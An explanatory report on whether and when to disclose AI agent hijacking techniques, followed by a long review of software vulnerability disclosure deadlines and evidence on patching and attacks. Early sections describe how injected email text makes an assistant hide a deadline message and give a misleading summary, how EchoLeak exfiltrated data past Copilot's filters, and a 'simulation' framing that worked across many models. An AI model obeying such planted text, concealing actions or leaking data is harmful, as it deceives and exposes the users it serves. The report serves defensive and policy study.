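# Should newly discovered agent hijacking techniques be published, and when?

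## What is agent hijacking, and what is there to disclose?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on a user's behalf, such as by reading mail, browsing the web, running code or booking appointments. Agent hijacking, which researchers also call indirect prompt injection, means taking control of an agent through instructions hidden in the material it reads. Strangers wrote much of that material, so anyone who can send an email or put up a web page can try it.

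Someone who discovers a new way to hijack agents has to decide whether to publish it. Publishing it may help companies and users defend themselves, but it may also give attackers a method they had not thought of. People in software security have argued about the same dilemma for decades and have settled on practices such as giving the maker of a faulty program a fixed number of days to fix it before publishing the flaw. Whether those practices suit agents depends largely on what there is to publish.

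### How a hijacking works

The language model inside an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around the model finds requests in that text, such as a request to open the inbox, carries them out, and adds the results to the model's input. The model then uses the longer input to write its next request. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes this loop in its catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The loop is dangerous because it puts text from untrusted sources into the same input that determines what the agent does next.

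Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. The security company Gray Swan, which hosted it, built 41 simulated tasks with its partners, each with a slot for the attacker's text. One of them runs like this:

1. A user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails.
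2. The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the contents of the inbox. One message concerns a critical deadline. Another looks like marketing, and the attacker has written its body.
3. That body contains an instruction to mark the deadline message as read and to leave it out of the summary.
4. The model follows the instruction as if the user had given it, and issues the command that marks the message as read.
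5. The assistant presents a normal-looking summary of the remaining mail, and the user has no reason to look further.

The assistant already had permission to mark messages as read, and a user might well ask it to do so. The attack involved no stolen password or malware. The organisers chose harmful actions close to the agent's ordinary work. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if a program confirmed that the agent had carried out the harmful command and an AI grader found no trace of the attack in the agent's reply. A suspicious user could in principle open the log of everything the agent did, but Dziemian and colleagues think such logs are too long for anyone to check in practice.

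The competition was easier for attackers than real conditions usually are. Participants could see the conversation in advance and knew which command they had to trigger, whereas a real attacker would have to guess that a deadline email existed. The example is therefore good evidence of how a hijacking works, but much weaker evidence of how often one would succeed outside a test.

The word "hidden" can also be slightly misleading, because the instructions are sometimes in plain view. Some attackers use invisible characters or white text on a white page. But *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which classifies six publicly documented cases, includes one in which the attacker posted an issue (a public bug report) in a GitHub repository. Anyone could read the text, and it looked like a legitimate problem to investigate. It was hidden only in the sense that a stranger had put an instruction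 where the agent would normally find information.

A model can act on a sentence in a marketing email because, as *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* explains, current agents generally have to combine the developer's trusted instructions with other data in one input. Attackers exploit this lack of separation. The report's publisher, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), treats hijacking as a new form of an old security problem. Databases had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers solved it by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never executes it.

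Language models have no equivalent, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a UK National Cyber Security Centre post by David C. A model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text so far, without any internal distinction between data and instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritize some passages, or they can label the untrusted ones, but the underlying technology still lacks that distinction. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever fix prompt injection as completely as programmers fixed SQL injection.

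### Why jailbreaking is a different problem

People often confuse hijacking with jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do something its developer has tried to prevent. The programmer Simon Willison (2024) complained that writers kept using "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Even the security organisation OWASP lists jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, as McHugh (2026) notes in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*. For the question of disclosure it is better to keep them apart, and NIST gives the simplest test, which is to ask who the attacker is. The user carries out a jailbreak, while a third party carries out a hijacking, often with the user as the victim.

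A case from June 2026 is typical of the jailbreaking debate. The US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5 after learning of a way around the model's restrictions. According to the security expert Katie Moussouris, whom Willison quotes, testers gave the model insecure code and asked for a security review, which it refused to do. They then asked it to fix the code, which it did, and with some manual work they turned the results into scripts for testing the patches. Moussouris thought the model had behaved exactly as it should. Whether she or the government was right, the people prompting the model got what they wanted, and no user was deceived.

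Publishing a jailbreak helps users obtain something a company would rather withhold, whereas publishing a hijacking technique helps strangers act against users. The company can at least watch for a jailbreak and close the accounts of people who abuse it. Closing accounts doesn't work against hijacking, because the account being misused belongs to the victim.

Hijacking and jailbreaking overlap when a hijacker wants the agent to do something it would normally refuse, because the hidden text must then include a jailbreak as well. McHugh distinguishes attacks that overcome a model's refusals from attacks that only steer how the agent uses permissions it already has. The email case is the second kind. Teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests would not obviously help there, since marking a message as read is not dangerous.

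### Weaknesses in the model and flaws in the product

A hijacking exploits a weakness in the model, and may also exploit a flaw in the software a company has built around it. A model-level weakness is a tendency learned in training, such as obeying instructions found in data, and changes to ordinary code can't remove it. A product-level flaw is a bug in the surrounding software that engineers can fix like any other.

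EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, relied on product-level flaws to get data out. In McHugh's description, the attacker sent one long email that repeated its instructions under many topic headings, so that Copilot was likely to retrieve it whatever the user asked about. The instructions made Copilot put private data in the web address of an image, so that loading the image would send the data away. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. One removed links from Copilot's output but missed a less common way of writing them. The other allowed images only from approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward the request to the attacker. An engineer can extend the filter and shorten the list of approved addresses without retraining a model.

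The competition turned up a weakness that is much harder to repair. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 successful attacks, nearly identical in wording, that presented the agent's situation as a simulation. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models from several companies, which share no faulty line of code that one of them could correct. The researchers suggest that the weakness comes from something the models have in common, such as how developers train them to follow instructions. This is an inference from the pattern of successes, but a reasonable one. A single participant contributed all 63 attacks, so one person can hold a method that affects much of the industry.

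Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell identified a possible mechanism in research that Willison summarised in June 2026. Developers put tags around each part of a model's input to show whether it comes from the user, the developer or the model's own earlier reasoning. The researchers found that models rely more on a passage's style than on its tag. When they reworded attack texts to keep the meaning but no longer match the style of the source they imitated, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

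Many real discoveries will contain both sorts of fault. EchoLeak could start only because Copilot acted on instructions in an email, and closing the two gaps in the software does not change that tendency. A vendor might therefore fix part of a discovery within weeks while the rest still works on the next product.

### What a finder could publish

"Publishing a hijacking" can mean at least six things. The table lists them for the email case, ordered very roughly by how much work each leaves for an attacker.

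| What the finder releases | What it would be in the email case |
|---|---|
| The existence of a weakness | A statement that text in an email can control some mail assistants |
| The affected products | The names and versions of those assistants |
| A defence | Advice to remove the assistant's power to alter messages while it reads mail from strangers |
| The technique | The general way of presenting an instruction so that the model treats it as the user's |
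| A working payload | The exact text of the email |
| A full attack tool | A program that writes such emails for many targets and keeps the ones that succeed |

Disclosure can stop after the first two rows. Project Zero, Google's team for finding security flaws, keeps a public list of what it has recently reported, called *Reporting Transparency*. One entry shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on 30 October 2026 and that the deadline for a fix is 28 January 2027, but it doesn't describe the flaw. A similar notice about a mail assistant would reveal slightly more, since anyone could guess that the attack arrives by email, but working that out is not the hard part of the attack.

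Publishing a defence is often safe, but a precise defence can imply how the attack works. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020), from an international association of security response teams, warns companies that publishing a fix can reveal the same vulnerability in other companies' products. General advice carries less of this risk. David C passes on a rule that a model handling text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. This rule would have protected the deadline email, and it doesn't mention how to phrase an attack.

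Turning a technique into a payload is easier for agents than for most software, because a payload is ordinary language and, as McHugh stresses, many different wordings can produce the same action. Once the technique is public, withholding one particular wording may not protect anybody for long. For the same reason, a filter that blocks a published wording will miss the next paraphrase. A tested payload still has some value, though. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed the second time, so an attacker who knows only the technique still needs trial and error.

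Attack tools already exist for legitimate testing. Developers have used one of them, Gray Swan's Shade, to evaluate leading models. A scenario library is a reusable set of simulated tasks with places to insert attacks, like the inbox in the example. It is easy to mistake for an attack tool, but it contains no attack on its own.

### The vocabulary of disclosure

In computer security, the finder is the person who discovers a weakness, and the vendor is the company responsible for the product. Full disclosure means publishing all the details immediately, whether or not a fix exists. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed date. OpenSSF's *Guidance for Security Researchers to Coordinate Vulnerability Disclosures with Open Source Software* encourages coordinated disclosure, and Project Zero (2019) practises a strict version with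 a 90-day limit.

An embargo is the period during which a reported weakness is kept from the public. FIRST recommends giving vendors a reasonable embargo unless there is clear evidence that the weakness is already public or that attackers are using it. If users need protection before a fix is available, the vendor can offer a workaround, such as disconnecting the assistant from their mail.

A proof of concept demonstrates that a weakness is real, usually with a harmless result. Turning that demonstration into a damaging attack can take considerable skill for a conventional bug, but for an agent it may take changing only one sentence. Dziemian and colleagues identified families of attacks that could be adapted from one harmful goal to another by changing a few words, so a finder who publishes a harmless demonstration may in effect have published a harmful one.

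A CVE is a public identifier used to track a known software vulnerability. EchoLeak's is CVE-2025-32711. CVEs suit a flaw in a particular product better than a tendency that nine models share. Bug bounty programmes pay outsiders for reporting security faults, and FIRST mentions bounties among the incentives that can dissuade finders from publishing early.

Most of this vocabulary presupposes an eventual fix. FIRST defines exposure as the time between a vulnerability's discovery and the point when nobody can exploit it any longer. A model-level weakness may never reach that point, in which case an embargo "until the fix" has no natural end.

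### Three decisions

The title question is really three decisions, and a finder can answer each one differently for different parts of the same discovery.

Researchers can choose which rows of the table to release. Gray Swan and its partners published the competition's scenarios and testing software but left out most of the attack texts and described the most widely effective attack families only in outline, to prevent misuse. They did release 95 working attacks on Qwen, an open model, after checking that none worked on any closed model in the test.

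Who should receive the disclosure is a separate question, because a technique can be shared beyond the vendor without being made public. Each AI company in the partnership received the attacks on its own models and on open models, while the British and American government institutes received everything. CAISI says in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that it will use the data to improve its own security measurements. A customer who runs an agent on one of those models received the paper and the 95 attacks.

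Disclosure need not happen all at once either. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, describes a schedule in which Project Zero names the affected product within a week of reporting a flaw and withholds the details for up to 90 days, or until 30 days after a fix if the vendor meets that deadline. Someone who finds a hijacking technique could already name the affected product on that schedule. Withholding the details requires a date by which the delay will have done some good, and it is not clear how anyone would choose one for a weakness in the model itself.

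## Why do security researchers give software vendors a deadline?

Security researchers tried letting vendors decide when the public should learn of a flaw, and they also tried publishing everything immediately. They disliked both of these simpler policies and settled on fixed deadlines.

### From Bugtraq to 90 days

In the early 1990s, people who found a security flaw usually reported it to the vendor or to CERT, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University. The US government had funded CERT after a self-spreading program disrupted the early internet in 1988. CERT passed reports on to vendors and generally published nothing until a fix existed. Many system administrators suspected that intruders already knew about these flaws and that vendors would ignore them until customers found out. In 1993 Scott Chasin started the Bugtraq mailing list for people who preferred full disclosure. Its members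 posted flaws in detail, sometimes with code that exploited them, so a vendor might learn of a flaw at the same time as attackers did.

CERT, by then called the CERT Coordination Center, adopted a compromise. From October 2000, it would publish vulnerabilities 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not the vendor had a patch (CERT/CC, 2000). It would publish sooner if attackers were already using the flaw, and later if the fix required changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. It refused to distribute exploits, arguing that they help few people and that attackers use them to harm many.

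The deadline was meant to influence the people who found flaws as well as vendors. CERT/CC had noticed that when nobody published responsibly, finders often felt that going public was the only way to make a vendor act, so a guaranteed publication date gave them a reason to wait.

CERT/CC chose the 45-day limit by judgement rather than calculation. It thought 45 days was already hard for a large organisation to meet and that a shorter limit wouldn't help. The limit was flexible from the beginning, as Route Fifty (2000) reported. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still has the same limit, for the same reasons. The 45 days start when CERT/CC first tries to contact the vendor, and CERT/CC can negotiate a different date with the person who made the report.

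Google's researchers let vendors decide when flaws would be disclosed for more than a decade. According to Project Zero, many fixes took over six months, and some never came. When Google set up Project Zero in 2014, the team gave vendors 90 days and then published. The deadline was meant to give vendors an incentive, but the team was also worried that others would find the same flaws. There is no great hurry to fix a flaw if only the finder and the vendor know about it, but Project Zero saw growing evidence that attackers were finding or buying the same flaws that its researchers reported.

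Project Zero has applied its deadline far more strictly than CERT/CC. It made five exceptions in 12 years, according to its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*. The longest was for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in processor design that software updates could only partly make up for, whose details came out 216 days after Project Zero reported them.

### The deadlines in force in 2026

Since 2021, Project Zero has given vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and users 30 more to install the fix, a schedule known as "90+30". In July 2025 the team kept this schedule and added the early notices that name the affected product (Willis, 2025). The notices were mainly for companies that build on other companies' components. For example, a chip maker may have fixed its driver while the phone makers that use it have not yet passed the fix on, and Willis wanted those phone makers to know that a fix was coming.

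On 13 November 2026 Project Zero replaced 90+30 with a single deadline. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that the team would publish 90 days after reporting a flaw, whether or not the vendor had fixed it, and that the period would fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. AI is the main reason. Language models help attackers find flaws. They also help attackers work out what a patch repairs, so quickly that Silvanovich thinks it reasonable to assume no delay. On that assumption, the extra 30 days after a fix protect nobody and may give users a false sense of safety. The team also has far more flaws to report, in some products several a week where it once found a few a year, and it no longer has time to argue with vendors about whether each one counts as fixed.

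For now, the new rule gives vendors more time before publication if they patch quickly and less time if they patch slowly. If a company releases a patch on day 47, the details are now published on day 90 instead of day 77. If it releases the patch on day 85, they are also published on day 90, when previously it would have had until day 115.

Three days later, Anthropic published *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), which covers flaws the company finds in other people's software. Anthropic will cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. It argues that a 90-day embargo made sense when people could expect a flaw to stay private for months, but that when one model can find a bug, another is now increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic reports that rediscovery is rising but doesn't give a rate.

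| Who sets the deadline | Time allowed in December 2026 | Announced change | If attackers are already using the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days, negotiable | – | Usually less than 45 days |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, then 30 from 3 January 2028 | 7 days |
| Anthropic | 90 days | 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, from 1 January 2027 | 7 days |

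The two companies disagree on some details. Anthropic will still wait after a patch before releasing full technical details, but for 30 days instead of 45. Silvanovich considers that kind of delay pointless. Anthropic also gives vendors less time to fix more serious flaws. Silvanovich rejects sorting by severity because it determines how much harm an attacker can do with a flaw, not whether an attacker will find it.

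Anthropic and Project Zero both allow for repairs that can't be rushed. Anthropic will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure and for flaws in a technical specification, and Silvanovich expects Project Zero to keep granting rare exceptions for hardware.

The vendors that Silvanovich consulted had three objections to shortening the deadline immediately. Attackers would get details of unfixed flaws while vendors were still improving their processes. Engineers would set aside more dangerous bugs to work on whichever ones had a deadline. A vendor that knew it couldn't meet the deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in stages.

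Others are wary of letting the speed of AI determine how fast flaws are disclosed. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, a post for the software company Red Hat, argues that disclosure still has to be a human process based on trust. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes OpenAI's plan for flaws found by AI, which lets the maintainers of the affected software decide who learns of them first. French (2026), in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA began running its own system for coordinating vulnerability reports in September 2026. It replaced the one CERT/CC had hosted since 2020.

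### Working out the best deadline

CERT/CC set a 45-day deadline and Project Zero set a 90-day one, based on what they thought vendors could reasonably manage. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) instead treats the choice of deadline as an optimisation problem.

In this model, a well-meaning finder reports a flaw at time zero to a body such as CERT/CC, which tells the vendor and sets a protected period, or embargo, of length $T$. The vendor, knowing $T$, chooses a time $\tau$ to release a patch. The probability that attackers have found the flaw on their own by time $x$ is $F(x)$. If they can exploit it for a period $y$ before the patch arrives, users lose $l(y)$, which increases with $y$.

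When the vendor misses the deadline, so that $\tau$ is later than $T$, the expected loss to users is

$$L(\tau,T)=\int_0^T l(\tau-x)\,dF(x)+\bigl(1-F(T)\bigr)\,l(\tau-T).$$

The integral covers the case where attackers find the flaw during the protected period. If they find it on day $x$, they have $\tau-x$ days to use it. The other term covers the case where they haven't found it by the deadline, so they learn about it from the publication and have $\tau-T$ days to use it. If the vendor patches before the deadline, publication does no harm in this basic version, and the expected loss is the same integral taken only up to $\tau$.

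The vendor also has to pay for the patch, and this cost, $C(\tau)$, is higher for a quick patch because it takes engineers away from other work. The best outcome for society minimises $C(\tau)+L$, but the vendor minimises $C(\tau)+\lambda L$, where $\lambda$ is the share of its users' losses that it bears, for example through lost sales or a damaged reputation. Since $\lambda$ is usually less than one, the vendor bears the full cost of hurrying but only part of the losses from delay, so it patches later than would be best for society.

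Suppose, for example, that a flaw does users one unit of harm for every day on which attackers know about it and no patch exists, and that attackers are equally likely to find it on any of the first 200 days. By day 90 there is a 45% chance that they have found it, so if the flaw is still secret, one more day of delay does users 0.45 units of harm on average. If $\lambda$ is a quarter, the vendor bears about 0.11 units of that. It won't put in 0.3 units of work to finish a day earlier, although users would gain more than that. Once the flaw is public, attackers certainly know about it. An extra day then does users a full unit of harm, of which the vendor bears 0.25, so the vendor has more than twice as much reason to hurry.

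A deadline does the most good when the threat of publication is enough to make the vendor release a patch in time. If the vendor misses the date, publication exposes users to attacks they can't yet patch against. The table applies the formula to the same example, and then to a case in which attackers find flaws twice as fast. It leaves out the vendor's own costs.

| What happens | Expected damage if attackers find the flaw within 200 days | Expected damage if they find it within 100 days |
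|---|---|---|
| Secrecy, patch on day 90 | 20.3 | 40.5 |
| 45-day deadline, patch on day 45 | 5.1 | 10.1 |
| 45-day deadline, patch on day 90 | 50.1 | 55.1 |
| Immediate publication, patch on day 45 | 45.0 | 45.0 |

Immediate publication does badly here, even though the vendor patches in half the time, because attackers know about the flaw for all 45 days. Arora, Telang and Xu found a similar pattern in their simulations, where immediate publication cost 300 to 400 percent more than the best policy. The best policy also cost 25 to 45 percent less than secrecy when $\lambda$ was low. When $\lambda$ is close to one, the vendor already takes its users' losses seriously, so a deadline helps less.

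These percentages depend on the values that Arora, Telang and Xu chose for their simulations, so nobody should expect to see them in practice. But in the simulated cases, a body that publishes much too early does far more damage than one that never publishes.

The right-hand column of the table helps explain why Project Zero and Anthropic are shortening their deadlines. When attackers find flaws faster, a 45-day deadline is about 30 units better than secrecy if the vendor meets it, instead of 15, and only about 15 units worse if the vendor misses it, instead of 30. Both results improve because secrecy protects users less then.

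An embargo sometimes protects very little. The researcher Hyunwoo Kim recently agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw called Dirty Frag secret for five days. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch ready. In this case $F(x)$ was high almost from the start, though one case can't establish how common that is.

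### What the model leaves out

The vendor in the model believes that publication will happen at $T$. That assumption fits Project Zero better than CERT/CC, whose date is negotiable. A vendor that expects to get an extension if it asks has less reason to hurry. Negotiable dates avoid some needless harm in hard cases, but they also reduce the pressure on vendors that could easily meet the deadline.

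The basic formula also leaves out what happens after a patch is released. Willis points out that one company's fix may have to be included in another company's product before users can get it, and that users then have to install it. Arora, Telang and Xu deal with part of this in an extension where the vendor also chooses the quality of the patch, which affects how many users apply it. In that version, a longer protected period doesn't always lead to a better patch.

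The formula also assumes that publication gives attackers a usable attack on the same day. Project Zero long disputed this for its own reports, arguing that most described only one of the several flaws an attack needed, and that an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could probably have managed without the report. How often attacks follow publication is a separate empirical question. But the assumption is probably more realistic now than it was in 2008, given how quickly Silvanovich says attackers can turn a patch into an exploit. It may be even more realistic for hijacking techniques, because they are written in ordinary language.

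The model includes only one vulnerability, so it can't address the complaint that deadlines pull engineers away from more dangerous bugs. Real vendors have many vulnerabilities to fix and a limited number of engineers. The complaint has some basis, since Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritize its reports over those without a deadline. It hopes that once more researchers set deadlines, vendors will go back to prioritizing by impact. That seems optimistic to the extent that vendors have too few engineers to meet all the deadlines.

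Finally, a vendor that is willing to pay for a patch can usually produce one for most software bugs, but it is doubtful that it can do so for a model-level weakness.

### When users can protect themselves

Arora, Telang and Xu extend the model to include workarounds that only some users can apply, such as turning off the affected feature until a patch arrives.

Publication is less dangerous when a workaround exists, and it helps the users who can apply one. In the table's case where the vendor misses a 45-day deadline and patches on day 90, the expected damage falls from 50.1 units to 27.6 if half of the users can protect themselves completely on the day of publication. Workarounds are therefore a reason to publish earlier, because the users who can act on the information get it sooner.

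But the vendor also has less to fear from publication. In the example, users now lose 0.5 units instead of 1 for each day of delay after publication, because half of them are safe. Under secrecy, they already lost 0.45 units from a day's delay on day 90. A vendor that feels a quarter of these losses would hardly notice the difference, so the deadline is barely a threat anymore.

The users without a workaround may then be worse off than if nobody had one. Suppose the vendor would patch on day 45 if all of its users would otherwise be exposed, but takes until day 90 if half of them have a workaround. The protected half are still exposed for 45 days, so they gain nothing. The others are exposed for 90 days, the last 45 of them with the flaw public, and their expected damage per user is about ten times higher. Large companies with their own security staff are more likely than small ones to be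 in the protected half, and they may also be the customers whose complaints the vendor would have listened to.

The size of this effect depends on how strongly the vendor reacts, and the example assumes a strong reaction. A finder who publishes a workaround shouldn't count on it to replace pressure on the vendor to fix the flaw, and should consider who will be able to use it. For instance, disconnecting an assistant from email is easy for someone who rarely uses it there, but disruptive for a business that has built its customer service around that connection.

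### Do vendors really patch faster?

A deadline only makes sense if publication, or the fear of it, changes what vendors do. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) tested this in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, using records from CERT/CC and the security site SecurityFocus. They followed 420 vulnerabilities. Several vendors often ship the same faulty component, so these produced 1,429 cases, each pairing one vulnerability with one vendor that had to fix it.

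They estimated that disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch about two and a half times as likely to do so at any given moment, and that instant disclosure would bring patches forward by about 35 days. Vendors also patched severe flaws sooner than minor ones, and open-source vendors were faster than closed-source ones. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed.

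This supports the assumption that vendors respond to publicity, but it doesn't support instant disclosure. In the invented example above, if instant disclosure led the vendor to release its patch on day 55 instead of day 90, users would face 55 units of expected damage, compared with about 20 if the flaw were kept secret and patched on day 90.

The estimate also has a weakness common to studies of this kind, because the published flaws weren't chosen at random. If finders tend to keep the most dangerous flaws private, and vendors hurry to fix dangerous flaws, then private reports will seem to get faster patches even if publicity does speed vendors up. If finders go public mainly when a vendor ignores them, that also distorts the comparison. Arora and colleagues accounted for severity, but couldn't measure everything a finder knew when deciding whether to publish.

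The Shape of Code's blog post *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalysed data shared by Arora and colleagues, covering 2001 to 2003. After adjusting for severity and other factors, it concludes that privately reported flaws took 35% longer to patch than publicly disclosed ones, or 63% longer in a revised model. In the raw data, the publicly disclosed flaws took longer, which the post suggests is because finders kept the severe flaws private.

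That conclusion would back up the 2010 result, but the printed output doesn't clearly support it. The statistical model estimates the chance of a patch arriving at a given moment, so a positive number for private reports should mean their patches came sooner. The post says it means they came later. Either the post describes the variable the wrong way round or its author misread the sign.

Whichever explanation is right, the estimated effect of reporting privately also changes direction between 2002 and 2003. If the variable means what the post says, the printed coefficients imply that a private report of average severity was about 2.8 times as likely as a public one to get a patch at a given moment in 2001, 1.4 times as likely in 2002, and only 0.7 times as likely in 2003. Swapping the labels would reverse the direction in each year. The post calls the quality of its own model very poor,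 and the revised version fits only somewhat better.

The post also doesn't seem to use the sample behind Arora and colleagues' main result. It counts 2,081 patches, whereas they studied 1,429 cases, and it cites the US National Vulnerability Database as its source. The data may be the second, public dataset that they used as a check. On balance, the reanalysis is too muddled to overturn the 2010 finding or add much support to it.

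The age of the data is a bigger reason for caution. The flaws in the reanalysis date from just after CERT/CC adopted its 45-day rule and more than a decade before Project Zero existed. Vendors now deliver many updates automatically and often have permanent teams to handle reports. They also know that a finder may publish, so someone measuring the effect of publication today would be comparing it with private reports that already carry that threat. The measured difference might well be smaller, even if deadlines work better now than they did then.

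Between February 2015 and July 2025, Project Zero applied its deadline to 1,927 flaws. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day grace period, and the team published the other 60 without a patch. This looks much better than the decade when vendors set the date and many fixes took over six months. One vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years, and another began releasing security updates twice as often.

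Of the 298 flaws still unfixed after 90 days, vendors fixed 238 during the two-week grace period, which hints that they were working towards the deadline. It is only a hint because Project Zero granted the extra time when a vendor had already promised a fix within it. The longer comparison also has no control group. Vendors invested more in security during those years for many reasons, and Project Zero itself picked the two examples of improvement.

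There is also reason to doubt that other researchers would get the same results with a 90-day deadline. Project Zero has Google's name behind it, sends detailed reports, often suggests a fix, and has published on schedule often enough that vendors expect it to do so again. A researcher without that reputation would find it much harder to get the same response from vendors.

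## Do attacks rise after a software flaw is published?

Arora, Telang and Xu's model of deadlines assumes that attackers can use a flaw on the day it is published. If few attackers use published flaws, a missed deadline does much less harm than the model implies.

The cleanest test would be to publish some flaws at random, keep the rest secret and count the attacks on each group. That would be irresponsible, so researchers compare flaws that became public in the ordinary way. The people who find flaws choose which to publish, and their choices can distort the comparison, as in the studies of patch speed. Attacks on secret flaws are also hard to count, because security software mostly detects attacks that somebody has already described.

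### Attacks on decoy computers

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used data from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers without legitimate users, so any traffic that reaches them is suspicious. Their operators recorded this traffic during nine periods of five to seven days between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and searched the recordings for the signature of an attack on each one. Searching old recordings allowed them to recognise attacks made before a flaw became public.

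On average, a decoy received 0.55 attacks a day on each secret flaw, 0.45 on each public flaw without a patch, and 0.07 on each patched flaw. The secret flaws may have drawn the most attacks because they were more attractive to attackers, so Arora and colleagues also compared how attacks on each group changed from one period to the next. From those changes, they estimated that publication added 0.74 attacks a day and that patching a public flaw removed 0.48.

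Both estimates seem to depend on a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 a day in the third period to 0.28 in the fourth, but the calculation counts this as a rise of 1.96. With the sign corrected, publication adds only about 0.25 attacks a day and patching makes almost no difference. Even that increase mostly reflects a burst of attacks on secret flaws in the first five days of the study, which had died down by the next period.

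The results from the paper's other methods also conflict with each other. One method, which accounts for permanent differences between flaws, shows publication adding 0.11 attacks a day and a patch then adding another 0.17. Another, which also accounts for the passage of time and the many flaws that nobody attacked, shows that patching a public flaw removes about 31 attacks a day. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few heavily attacked flaws can easily swing the results.

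On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw was made public without a patch, but 16 days after a flaw was made public with one. Arora and colleagues conclude that patches help attackers work out how to exploit a flaw, although vendors may also have hurried to patch the flaws that were easiest to attack.

They acknowledge that honeypots probably exaggerate the share of crude attacks and miss attackers who target a particular organisation. Honeypots also count attempted attacks, which do no damage to anyone who has installed the patch.

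### Earlier attacks, but not necessarily more

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared flaws made public through full disclosure with flaws disclosed through a more limited process. After full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher and attacks spread faster and to more of the potential targets, but the total number of attacks was no higher.

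The same number of attacks can do more damage if they come earlier, because fewer users have installed a patch by then. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts on randomly chosen users. If 80% of users are unpatched, about 800 attempts succeed. If the attempts come later, when only 30% are unpatched, about 300 succeed.

Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure had a larger effect when many other flaws were being reported. They suggest that attackers may deliberately target busy periods, when security staff are overloaded. If so, full disclosure is probably riskier now than it used to be. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports 45% more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months.

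This comparison can't show what would have happened if the flaws had stayed secret, since even limited disclosure releases some information. Finders also choose how to disclose, and if they use full disclosure mainly against slow vendors, the vendors' slowness may have caused some of the early attacks.

### Before and after disclosure

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that isn't public yet. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for such attacks in the records of Symantec, the security company where they worked, which listed programs that customers had downloaded to 11 million computers. They searched for past downloads of files that antivirus software later identified as malicious, and counted a file as a zero-day attack if it had reached a customer before the flaw it exploited became public.

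They found 18 flaws that attackers had used in this way, including 11 that nobody had previously connected with zero-day attacks. The attacks had lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks reached fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000, depending on the flaw.

Part of that rise may come from Bilge and Dumitras counting downloads of the malicious files before disclosure but detections by antivirus software after it. Their method also missed 24 zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts knew about, often because the attackers had altered the file for each victim. If it missed early attacks on the 18 flaws for the same reason, the rise will look larger than it was. These problems could easily explain a doubling, but hardly an increase of several orders of magnitude.

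The result also covers only flaws that attackers were already using, for which a working exploit existed on the day of disclosure. For other flaws, somebody has to write an exploit first. Bilge and Dumitras looked separately at flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers began to exploit only after disclosure, and found that exploits appeared within 30 days for 42% of them. That figure excludes flaws that nobody ever attacked.

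The deadline model's formula uses the same daily loss whether attackers found a flaw privately or read about it after publication. Bilge and Dumitras's data suggest that private attacks usually reach few people and that publication lets many more attackers join in. If so, the formula understates the harm of publishing an unfixed flaw relative to keeping it secret. But this holds only for the number of victims. Attackers with a secret exploit tend to choose their targets carefully, and each victim may lose much more.

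The prospect of disclosure can also cause attacks. In 2011, attackers used an unpublished flaw against the security company RSA. They sent the same file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw became public, apparently to use the flaw as much as they could. A vendor's deadline could have the same effect if attackers learn of it.

### How soon do attacks begin now?

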